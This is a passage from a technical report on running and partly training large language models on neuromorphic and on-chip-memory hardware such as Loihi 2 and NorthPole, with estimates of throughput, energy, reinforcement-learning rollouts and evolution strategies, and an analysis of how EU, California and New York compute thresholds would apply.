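The model on Loihi 2 is called MatMul-free, short for "matrix-multiplication-free", because all its large weight matrices contain only the values −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a common scale. If the inputs are 5, 3 and 2 and the weights are 1, 0 and −1, the chip calculates 5 − 2 = 3 without multiplying. The model also replaces attention with a running state:

h[t] = f[t]·h[t−1] + (1 − f[t])·c[t]

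Here c is new information from the current token, and f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state h remains. This decay resembles the leak in a spiking neuron, so a Loihi 2 neuron can hold one number of the state in its own memory. As in SpikingBrain's linear attention, the state doesn't grow as the text gets longer. But the model's neurons send 16-bit numbers instead of simple pulses, so it isn't a spiking network.

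*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* reports up to three times the throughput at half the energy for a language model on Loihi 2, compared with similarly sized Transformers on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, an edge GPU module that draws at most 15 watts. The paper describes all its Loihi results as preliminary. The table lists the 24-chip test separately from estimates for the same model and for a later version.

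| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free on 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 405 | Preliminary measurement |
| The same, scaled up from one chip | 71.3 | 59 | Estimate |
| Sparser version on 24 chips | 224 | 75 | Projection |
| Qwen2 with 500 million parameters on the Jetson | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 | Measurement |

The energy measured on 24 chips was seven times the estimate from a single chip, so projections for larger systems need caution. The 24-chip test also left out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* estimates that including these layers would bring the total to 31 chips.

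The comparison with the Jetson also mixes the effects of the chip and the model. The Jetson ran ordinary Transformers with 16-bit weights because it didn't support the software that the MatMul-free model needs. Those Transformers can be much better models. Qwen averaged 51.1 on six tests, compared with 39.6 for the MatMul-free model and about 33 for guessing. Loihi 2's advantage was also smaller when reading long prompts. At 8,000 tokens, it was 1.7 times as fast as Qwen on the Jetson and used 16 percent less energy per token.

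The same paper reports that an H100 generated only 13.4 tokens per second with the MatMul-free model, a third of Loihi 2's speed. But in IBM's test, an H100 generated 406 tokens per second for one user with a model eight times as large, so the slower result is weak evidence of the GPU's limits. It probably comes from software that isn't optimized for generating one token at a time.

In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the model further so that it sets small activations to zero. Loihi 2 can skip the weights that these zeros would multiply, and it doesn't have to send the zeros between chips. The version that sets the most activations to zero skips 80 percent of the multiplications and loses about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing on four tests.

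Richter and colleagues estimated the new version's performance from the earlier measurements rather than running it on Loihi 2. They assumed that the chips' computing time would fall in proportion to the work skipped. Any fixed delays, such as the time chips spend waiting for one another at each step, would make the real gain smaller. Their most striking figure, 37 times the throughput of an edge GPU, applies to processing 500-token prompts and uses the slower of two Transformers. With 8,000-token prompts, the projected throughput is 6 times the GPU's.

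They also call MatMul-free the only billion-parameter language model on neuromorphic hardware, but their hardware data come from the 370-million-parameter version. They trained a sparser 2.7-billion-parameter version and report its accuracy but not its speed on a chip.

### A spiking model on an FPGA

*Neuromorphic spike-based large language model* (2025) describes a spiking model with 1.5 billion parameters that generated 161.8 tokens per second on an FPGA. An FPGA is not a neuromorphic chip, so this result shows what a circuit for spiking models might do but doesn't change what has been demonstrated on neuromorphic hardware.

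The reported 13.849 watts, or 86 millijoules per token, is dynamic power, which excludes what the chip draws when idle. The paper claims 19.8 times the energy efficiency and 2.2 times the throughput of an Nvidia A800, so the GPU must have generated about 74 tokens per second. The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower links to other GPUs. In IBM's test, an A100 running a model twice as large generated 282 tokens per second for one user and 3,190 for 64 users together. A better-optimized GPU would probably have been faster than the FPGA, though the FPGA might still have used less energy for a single user.

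### Fitting a trillion parameters

At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB, which would fill the core memory of about 2,600 NorthPole cards, or nine racks. This leaves no room for key-value caches or intermediate results. DeBole and colleagues' plans for smaller models suggest how much more space a working system needs:

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Cards needed for weights alone | Cards in IBM's plan | Speed measured |
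|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 GB | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Granite, 8 billion | 4 GB | 21 | 84 | Yes |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 10 GB | 53 | 104 | No |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 60 GB | 313 | 440 | No |

DeBole and colleagues also say that one rack could run a 70-billion-parameter model, but do not report testing this. If the number of NorthPole cards grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 3,700 cards at the ratio planned for the largest gpt-oss model, or 10,500 at the ratio used for Granite. The same model would need about 77,000 Loihi 2 chips, or 67 Hala Points, if each chip held roughly 13 million weights, as in the 24-chip test.

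A GPU system needs far fewer chips because each one has much more memory. A server with eight H100s could hold the 500 GB of weights, and one with eight of the newer H200s, which DigitalOcean lists at 141 GB each, would have over 600 GB to spare. Eight H100s could read all the weights in about 19 milliseconds, which would allow up to 50 tokens per second per user. NorthPole could respond faster, but 50 tokens per second is fast enough for many uses.

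Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the case for on-chip memory. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. A GPU with one user has to fetch only those, while NorthPole would have to keep all 46.7 billion on its chips, with many of them idle. A large batch reduces the GPU's advantage because different tokens need different experts, so the GPU fetches most of the model. It then needs more users so that each expert it fetches processes many tokens, and a popular service can provide them.

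Long texts are an even greater problem for NorthPole. The 84-card system can serve 28 users with 2,048 tokens each or 14 with 4,096, about 57,000 tokens in total either way, so a single 128,000-token conversation would not fit. For LLaMA-3 70B, Patel and Singh put the cache for such a conversation at 42.9 GB. If a frontier model's cache held as many values, stored at 8 bits each, one user's conversation would fill the memory of about 112 cards, and 25 such conversations would take up more space than the model's trillion weights. A model with a fixed-size state, like the one on Loihi 2, would avoid this problem, but SpikingBrain 2.0 lost much of its accuracy on long texts after a similar change.

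With very large batches, arithmetic speed limits performance, and NorthPole has no advantage over GPUs. The rack's peak is 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second at 30 kilowatts, or 2 trillion per watt. The H100-generation system in the TOP500 list reaches about 5.5 trillion per watt by Nvidia's peak figure, or half that if the GPU can't skip zeros in the weights. Nvidia's later Blackwell GPUs have more than twice the H100's memory bandwidth, which makes them faster with small batches too.

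Conventional inference chips can also keep weights on the chip. Groq's first chip has 230 MB of memory, about the same as NorthPole. The WSE-3 from Cerebras, a chip made from almost an entire silicon wafer, has 44 GB, so 12 of them could hold a trillion 4-bit weights. In 2024, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens per second per user for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Granite on NorthPole runs at about 360. Neither company presents its chip as neuromorphic, so fast inference from on-chip memory doesn't depend on copying the brain.

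Frontier models aren't the main target for DeBole and colleagues, who argue that many businesses would do better with smaller models trained for particular tasks, which cost less to run and respond faster. NorthPole suits these smaller models well, especially for software agents that make many short calls to a model in a row. But it is still a research prototype, and IBM hasn't published a price that would allow a comparison of cost per token.

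## Using inference chips inside training: rollouts and evolution strategies

An inference chip could do part of the training without calculating gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is inference. If reinforcement learning made up half of the reference run, inference chips could take over about 12 to 20 percent of the run's arithmetic. Evolution strategies replace the backward pass with many forward passes. They can adapt a finished model, but in pretraining they have needed far more computation than backpropagation.

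### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a cycle that repeats for every update:

1. The model generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each task in a batch.
2. A program or another model scores each attempt.
3. The trainer compares the scores and updates the weights by backpropagation.
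4. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate attempts.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average score for a task from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. If one of four attempts at a task succeeds, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt gets a value of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the update makes the successful answer more likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

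Generation usually takes up most of each training cycle. Gholipour and colleagues measured its share at 49 percent on one workload and 58 percent on another with longer reasoning, and they cite studies that found about 70, 85 and over 90 percent. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SRT* (2026) reports 65 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

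Generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller than its share of the time. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. Generation takes longer because memory reads limit how fast a GPU can produce text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common method, uses more inference. *HetRL* (2025) lists six tasks in PPO, four of which need only forward passes. If all the models are the same size, those four tasks take 8N of 20N FLOP, or 40 percent. Discarding failed or uninformative attempts before the update would raise the share further.

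### Post-training as a share of training

Some developers now use more computation for post-training than for pretraining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more computation to post-train the model than had been used to pretrain the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85 percent of the total computation to additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes some continued pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Cursor also started from another company's open model, Kimi K2.5, and a developer that pretrains its own frontier model may divide its computation differently.

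Research on how best to divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning is inconclusive. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget once pretraining has produced a strong enough model. A theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), finds that pretraining should get the largest share and that the share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Reports on real runs rarely resolve the question. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) urges researchers to publish how they divide computation between generation, updates and scoring.

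### Generating attempts on other chips

Developers can already use different chips for generation and updates. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, generated attempts on chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Iluvatar, while Nvidia H800s did all the weight updates. At the prices they list, the Iluvatar chip provides 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800 but 12 percent less arithmetic, so it is a better buy for generation than for updates. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, a pool of 16 Huawei and 16 Iluvatar chips produced the most tokens per dollar. These are conventional AI chips, but the same division of work would suit a neuromorphic chip.

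A fast chip such as NorthPole would be most useful for the slowest attempts. *EfficientRollout* describes one batch in which 99 percent of the attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. A GPU is least efficient when only a few attempts are still running. NorthPole would stay fast, but the 84-card system has room for only three attempts of 16,000 tokens each. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions attempts that span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

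The chips would also need new weights after every update. Li and colleagues connected their clusters with a 20-gigabit-per-second link. At that speed, sending the reference model's weights would take 13 minutes at 16 bits per weight, or just over 3 minutes at 4 bits. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation for a 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 20 minutes, so the transfer would be a substantial but not prohibitive delay. Faster links would shorten it, and the chips could keep generating with slightly outdated weights during the transfer.

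Adapting the weights to the chip is harder. IBM's adaptation of Granite to NorthPole took up to two weeks, far too long to repeat after every update. The developer would instead have to simulate the chip's rounding throughout training, so that a rounded copy of the weights always works well. With an analog chip, the developer would also have to reprogram the memory devices after each update.

### Numerical mismatch

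The chip that generates an attempt and the GPU that trains on it may assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces these differences to numerical precision, the order of additions and the points at which each program rounds its results. The update is calculated as if the attempts came from the model that the GPU is training, so ignoring the mismatch biases the gradient (*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, 2025) and can make training collapse (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*).

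The usual correction is importance sampling. If the generating chip gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the GPU gives it 0.40, the trainer multiplies that token's contribution by 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Small differences can compound over a long attempt. If the ratio were 0.99 for each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole attempt would be about 0.00004. In practice, the differences go both ways and partly cancel. Trainers also often correct each token separately and cap extreme ratios. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that correcting a token separately doesn't correct for differences in the probability of the text before it.

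Even GPUs have this problem when they generate with 8-bit numbers, and *FP8-RL* (2026) uses importance sampling to correct for it. On a chip with 4-bit weights or analog noise, the token probabilities would probably differ more from the GPU's. The chip would have to report the probability it actually used for every token, and larger corrections would make the gradient noisier.

### Learning without a backward pass

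Evolution strategies change the weights at random, test each changed model, and move towards the changes that improved its score. They need no derivatives, so a spike's missing slope doesn't matter, and the hardware can discard each layer's activations immediately. Patankar and Gowda (2026), in *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, give the estimator:

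gradient ≈ 1/(2Pσ) · Σ_i [F(θ + σε_i) − F(θ − σε_i)] · ε_i

θ is the list of weights, F is the score, ε_i is a list of random numbers, σ sets the size of the changes, and P is the number of pairs of tests. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both 0, and its score is −(a − 1)² − (b − 2)². The true gradient is 2 for a and 4 for b. With σ = 0.1, two pairs of tests give:

| Random direction ε | Score after adding σε | Score after subtracting σε | Difference ÷ 2σ | Estimate for a and b |
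|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −4.42 | −5.62 | 6 | (6, 6) |
| (1, −1) | −5.22 | −4.82 | −2 | (−2, 2) |
| Average | | | | (2, 4) |

The average is exactly right here because the two directions balance each other. Random directions would do so only approximately.

The first estimate for a is 6 instead of 2 because a test measures only the combined effect of changing both weights. With more weights, each weight's estimate includes noise from all the other weights. If d weights have gradients of similar size, the noise from one pair of tests is about √d times the signal. Averaging P pairs divides the noise by √P, so it takes about d pairs to make the noise as small as the signal. The reference model would need a trillion pairs for one accurate update. Training can use much noisier estimates with smaller steps, but it then needs more updates.

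### Low-rank perturbations

Testing random changes to a large model is also expensive because every test needs its own set of weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduce this cost with a method called EGGROLL. For each weight matrix, they build the random change E from two narrow matrices A and B:

E = ABᵀ/√r

The rank r is the number of columns in A and B, and it can be as low as 1. With r = 1, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers per test instead of 16.8 million. The hardware can also multiply the inputs from all the tests by the original weights in one batch, then add a correction for each test that takes little compute. On GPUs, this made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies, at up to 91 percent of the speed of plain inference.

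During an update, the machines exchange only their scores, because each can recreate the others' random numbers from shared seeds. A million scores take up about 4 MB, whereas conventional training of the reference model sends nearly 4 TB of gradients per copy. An analog chip could keep its stored weights fixed during the tests and calculate the corrections digitally, but it would still have to rewrite the weights at each update.

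The low-rank shortcut saves computation but doesn't remove the noise of evolution strategies. Using a simplified model, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that rank-1 changes add only 0.098 percent to the sampling variance for matrices 4,096 wide. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update approaches the true gradient in very large models if the random changes are small enough. But that result describes the average over all possible random changes, so it doesn't establish how many tests are needed.

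### Results on spiking networks and language models

Patankar and Gowda used EGGROLL to train a spiking network with about 149,000 weights on N-MNIST, an event-camera version of MNIST. The network reached 79.2 percent accuracy, compared with 94.0 percent for surrogate gradients. They attribute the gap partly to a limited budget of 100 updates. They report that EGGROLL was 2.2 times as fast per update as ordinary evolution strategies. However, they tested EGGROLL's weight changes in parallel and the ordinary version's one after another, so the low rank of EGGROLL's changes may not explain the whole speedup. They call the method compatible with neuromorphic hardware, but ran it on a consumer GPU and did not measure energy use.

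Evolution strategies do better at fine-tuning language models. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model on arithmetic puzzles and reached 35 percent accuracy, compared with 23 percent for GRPO in the same time on the same GPU. The advantage came partly from EGGROLL's lower memory use, which let the GPU generate 1,024 attempts at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. They also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13 to 30 percent after 12 hours on 32 GPUs, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit integer weights, which is closer to what a neuromorphic chip could store. Kaya and Hashemi later halved the number of tests per random direction and tried their method in 14 post-training settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. When both methods ran for the same time, theirs beat EGGROLL in 11 individual tests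 and never did significantly worse.

Fine-tuning is probably easier because the model already has most of the abilities it needs, so fewer directions matter. Backpropagation also has less of an advantage when an attempt thousands of tokens long receives a single score than in pretraining, where every token provides a useful error signal.

The pretraining experiment by Sarkar and colleagues was much smaller. They trained a recurrent network with six layers, each 256 units wide, to predict text one character at a time using only 8-bit integers. Its loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. But the best result required 1,048,576 random changes per update and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The Transformer was also a weak baseline because it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of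 Adam. If the reference run needed 180 times as many GPU-hours, it would cost about $88 billion at the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The factor would probably be larger for a model with a trillion weights, because the noise grows with the number of weights.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use inference to produce training material. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. For some of these tasks, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. Cursor also uses a form of distillation that inserts a hint where the model made a mistake. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it gave with the hint.

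Generating text for another model to learn from is the simplest way to use an inference chip in training. The teacher's weights stay fixed, so they don't need constant reloading, and a student that learns only from the text doesn't need matching probabilities. If a tenth of the reference run's 83 trillion tokens were synthetic, about 100 copies of IBM's 84-card NorthPole system could generate them in 90 days with the 8-billion-parameter Granite model. A larger teacher would need many more cards. If the teacher is much larger than the student, generation can take up most of the computation. A trillion-parameter teacher uses 2×10^12 FLOP to generate each token, while a 100-billion-parameter student uses 6×10^11 FLOP to train on it.

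This work often falls outside the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 and, over later periods, 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's. The rest includes synthetic data, but also experiments and unreleased models, so these estimates don't show how much inference chips could take over.

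### How much of the reference run could move

The answer depends mainly on how much of the run is reinforcement learning. The table assumes the rest is pretraining by backpropagation. The last row uses Cursor's 85 percent as a high case.

| Reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP | Share that could move with generation only | Share that could move with all of PPO's forward-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
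| 10% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 85% | 21% | 34% |

In the middle case, inference chips would do 6×10^25 to 1×10^26 FLOP of the work in place of GPUs. The share of GPU time this frees could be larger than the share of FLOP it moves, because GPUs generate text inefficiently. If reinforcement learning took half of the run's GPU-hours and generation took 70 percent of that half, moving generation to inference chips would save about a third of the run's GPU-hours.

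Generating rollouts on inference chips might not save energy. In the middle case, the model would generate about 31 trillion tokens. Scaling up the 0.44 joules per token estimated for NorthPole's 8-billion-parameter test gives about 480 gigawatt-hours, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire Grok 4 run. A system with fewer idle cards would use less energy, but GPUs can also save energy by generating many attempts at once.

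GPUs would still do all the pretraining, calculate every weight update in reinforcement learning, and store the 16 TB of training state. Evolution strategies could in principle let a developer without GPUs fine-tune an existing model on inference chips, but the published language-model experiments all ran on GPUs.

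## What follows for rules on training runs

Rules on large training runs still cover the language models that researchers have run on neuromorphic chips, because developers trained those models on conventional hardware and can estimate the computation in the usual way. The rules would need to change if neuromorphic chips replaced conventional hardware for pretraining. Counts of operations would probably become unreliable first, while legal duties on developers would be affected least.

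### Why governments use compute

The standard case for regulating AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Computing power, or compute, has four properties that make control easier:

- It is detectable, because a large run needs thousands of chips in a data center that draws a lot of power.
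- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to provide chips.
- It is quantifiable, because developers can measure and report it and others can check the figures.
- Its supply is concentrated. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits.

Only some of this depends on GPUs. A supplier can withhold a neuromorphic chip as easily as a GPU. Detection depends on how much power the run needs. Based on Hala Point's figures, a 90-day reference run would need between 8.4 and 220 megawatts, compared with 144 on H100s. Measurement requires an agreed way of counting operations, which is harder on chips that skip some of them. How concentrated the supply is depends partly on how advanced the manufacturing has to be. NorthPole uses a 12-nanometer process, which doesn't need EUV machines, so more factories could produce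 similar chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that progress in algorithms and hardware could weaken controls on compute, and that some dangerous specialized models need little compute. They recommend periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover.

### The thresholds in law

The reference run would exceed all three of the main legal thresholds:

| Law | Threshold | Operations named | Status in October 2026 | Reference run ÷ threshold |
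|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Floating-point | In force | 50 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | In force | 5 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 5 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can contest the classification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

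These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment delayed other parts of the law but left these duties on schedule.

The EU threshold may change. The AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect developments such as "increased hardware efficiency", which could include gains from neuromorphic chips. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update.

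In California and New York, the strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026. The original version covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies that 10^26 FLOP costs about $98 million. A developer could have escaped the original version by using cheaper hardware, even for a much larger run.

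A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but some papers still cite it as current.

The two state laws' mention of integers matters for chips such as NorthPole and Loihi 2, which mostly use integer arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues have already trained a small language model entirely with 8-bit integers. Read literally, the EU rule would count none of that run's operations toward its threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", but don't explicitly mention integers. The Commission could close this gap by adding a sentence to the guidelines. Until then, it could designate a capable model individually.

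### When a converter becomes the provider

A company that converts someone else's model for a neuromorphic chip becomes the provider of the converted model only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

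Converting Qwen2.5-7B into SpikingBrain-7B took about 0.8 percent of the original compute. The table also shows two hypothetical conversions of the reference model, one using 150 billion tokens and one using exactly 1 percent of the original compute.

| Conversion | Compute used | Limit if the original compute is known | Limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 6.3×10^21 | 2.5×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
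| Reference model, 150 billion tokens | 9×10^23 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Reference model, 1 percent of original compute | 5×10^24 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |

The first two conversions fall below both limits. In the last case, the company would become a provider only if it could not find or estimate the original compute. A published estimate from a group such as Epoch AI could therefore relieve it of these duties.

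If a conversion stays below the limit, the original provider keeps the duties for the model. For Qwen, that would be Alibaba, if it had placed the model on the EU market. The provider of an open-weight model below the systemic-risk level may be exempt from the documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The converter has none of these duties, though it may have others if it builds the model into a product. If the original provider has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that sells a product containing the model in the EU becomes the model's provider.

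Above the limit, the converter has to document its changes and the data it used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the converter must also notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. A developer can't avoid its duties by converting its own model, because the guidelines treat all its later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The one-third test can miss modifications that take little compute but change a model a great deal. After very little further training, SpikingBrain 2.0 was much worse at long texts than the model it came from. A conversion might also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The European Commission calls the test indicative and requires case-by-case assessment, so it could still treat such a change as significant. But its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

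According to Davis Polk, both state laws count compute differently, by adding the compute used for later training to that of the original model. A converted version of the reference model would therefore remain above 10^26 operations, although it's less clear that a company responsible for only the last 1 percent of that compute would count as its developer.

### Counting rollouts and synthetic data

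For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission says that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data doesn't count, and neither does compute used to train the teacher model in distillation.

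The general rule almost certainly covers reinforcement-learning rollouts, though the guidelines don't mention them by name, since a rollout is private text that the developer generates to improve the model. The exemption for training reward models doesn't extend to rollouts. But for models below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which makes it easier to argue that generating rollouts is excluded.

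Using neuromorphic chips for rollouts therefore wouldn't lower the legal total. Suppose a run takes 1.1×10^25 FLOP, half of it for reinforcement learning, and inference chips generate all the attempts. By the earlier estimate, generation takes a quarter of that half, so the GPUs perform about 9.6×10^24 FLOP. The run is still above the EU threshold, but a regulator who looked only at the GPU cluster would conclude that it was below.

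### The argument that neuromorphic systems escape regulation

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that neuromorphic systems undermine three regulatory tools. They say that compute thresholds no longer apply, audits of a model's weights become obsolete, and it becomes unclear how to track consent and bias in training data.

The paper cites IBM's headline comparison of NorthPole with an H100, which concerns inference, and concludes that rules based on FLOP may miss powerful systems. But the thresholds apply to the compute used in training, which doesn't change when someone later runs the model on a more efficient chip. The paper also defines FLOPs as operations per second, whereas the laws count total operations, so a slow machine can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

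Kashif and colleagues also suggest that NorthPole performs roughly a hundredth as many operations as an H100. This is implausible, because NorthPole uses no spikes and runs ordinary matrix multiplications. A 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. Their argument would be stronger for a spiking chip that trained a large model and skipped many of the operations, but they give no example of one.

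Weights would be harder to audit on a chip that keeps learning after its release. For example, a medical device might change its behavior after an auditor approves it. But the language models on NorthPole and Loihi 2 have fixed weights that engineers load from outside, so an auditor could inspect the same files. Weights can still be accessible when a chip learns. When Renner and colleagues trained a network on Loihi, they corrected its weights after each pass through the data. Analog chips are harder to audit because reading a conductance gives an approximate value and a copy on another chip behaves slightly differently.

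Kashif and colleagues propose that chips report what fraction of their weights has changed over a given period. If the weights on 1.2 million of a Loihi 2 chip's 120 million connections changed, the chip would report 1 percent. A sudden rise could reveal tampering, but this figure doesn't show how far the weights moved or what the changes did. A few well-chosen changes might disable a safeguard, while many tiny ones might have no effect. A regulator would still need to save copies of the weights and test the device again.

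The concern about data is justified for devices that learn from a camera or microphone while in use. A manufacturer can document the data it used before sale, but not all the data the device will later learn from. The EU's one-third test would be little help, because even Hala Point, at the rate that excludes skipped work, would need more than ten years to perform a third of Qwen2.5-7B's training compute. Privacy and product-safety rules suit such devices better than training thresholds do. None of the large language models covered so far has this problem, because their developers trained them on collected datasets.

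As an alternative to counting FLOP, Kashif and colleagues suggest requiring makers of chips for edge devices to publish the energy used per output. This would help buyers compare chips but would reveal little about how dangerous a model is. The model in IBM's test used far less energy per token on NorthPole than on an H100, but its abilities were nearly the same on both. Energy figures are also easy to misread. Kashif and colleagues give 0.0025 millijoules per image for Loihi 2, but the study they cite measured the original Loihi, and the figure leaves out most of the energy the board used.

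### If neuromorphic training worked

If someone found a way to pretrain frontier models on neuromorphic chips, regulators would first have trouble agreeing on how many operations a training run used. Hala Point's advertised speed is 26 times the rate that appears to exclude skipped work. A developer who counted only the operations actually performed might report the reference run as 1.9×10^25 FLOP instead of 5×10^26. The lower figure is above the EU threshold but below those of California and New York. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and developers could not meet that standard without a rule on whether to count skipped work.

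The simplest solution is to count every operation as if the chip had skipped nothing. The guidelines' formula for ordinary language models, six operations per parameter per token, already does this. But a new learning method might not have a backward pass, and it might learn a different amount from each operation than backpropagation does. Regulators would then have to reassess how much compute makes a model dangerous. The present thresholds would be too high for a very efficient method, and they would cover weak models if the method were as inefficient as evolution strategies have been in pretraining.

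Rules that identify AI hardware by the speed of each chip would also become less reliable. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, meaning high-end chips for data centers. One Loihi 2 chip performs at most 17 trillion operations per second, less than 1/200 of an H100's listed peak, so a registry with a high minimum speed would omit it. They also discuss limiting the speed of links between chips to prevent large training runs. This limit would work less well against evolution strategies, in which chips exchange only scores instead of gradients.

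Electricity use might also be a weaker sign of a training run. A reference run at the lowest power estimate for Hala Point would be easier to hide than one on GPUs, but that estimate depends on the machines' advertised peak speed. If the machines could not skip any operations, they would draw more power than the GPUs. Power is already a poor signal near the EU threshold, because a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3 megawatts on H100s.

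Regulators would probably have years of warning before a frontier run, but less before a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Loihi experiment used about 3.5×10^12 FLOP, so reaching the threshold would take more than 12 years even if such experiments grew tenfold every year. But the increase could be more sudden, because large machines already exist. With a suitable algorithm, one Hala Point could perform 6×10^21 operations in 90 days without skipping any, more than a billion times the computation in the Loihi experiment. Dresden's SpiNNaker2 machine could reach 10^25 in about two years at its estimated peak speed, or 15 years at a seventh of that speed. The reference run would need far more chips than anyone has built, and their production would be hard to keep secret.

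Chip manufacturing would therefore remain a useful point of control, even if older factories could make some of the chips. Kashif and colleagues describe the neuromorphic supply chain as immature, with small production runs and specialized designs, so a government would have few manufacturers to monitor at first. Analog memory might keep supply concentrated for longer because some types use materials that are hard to combine with ordinary chip circuits. Large sites would also remain somewhat visible, since the reference run needs millions of Loihi 2 chips even in the most favorable case.

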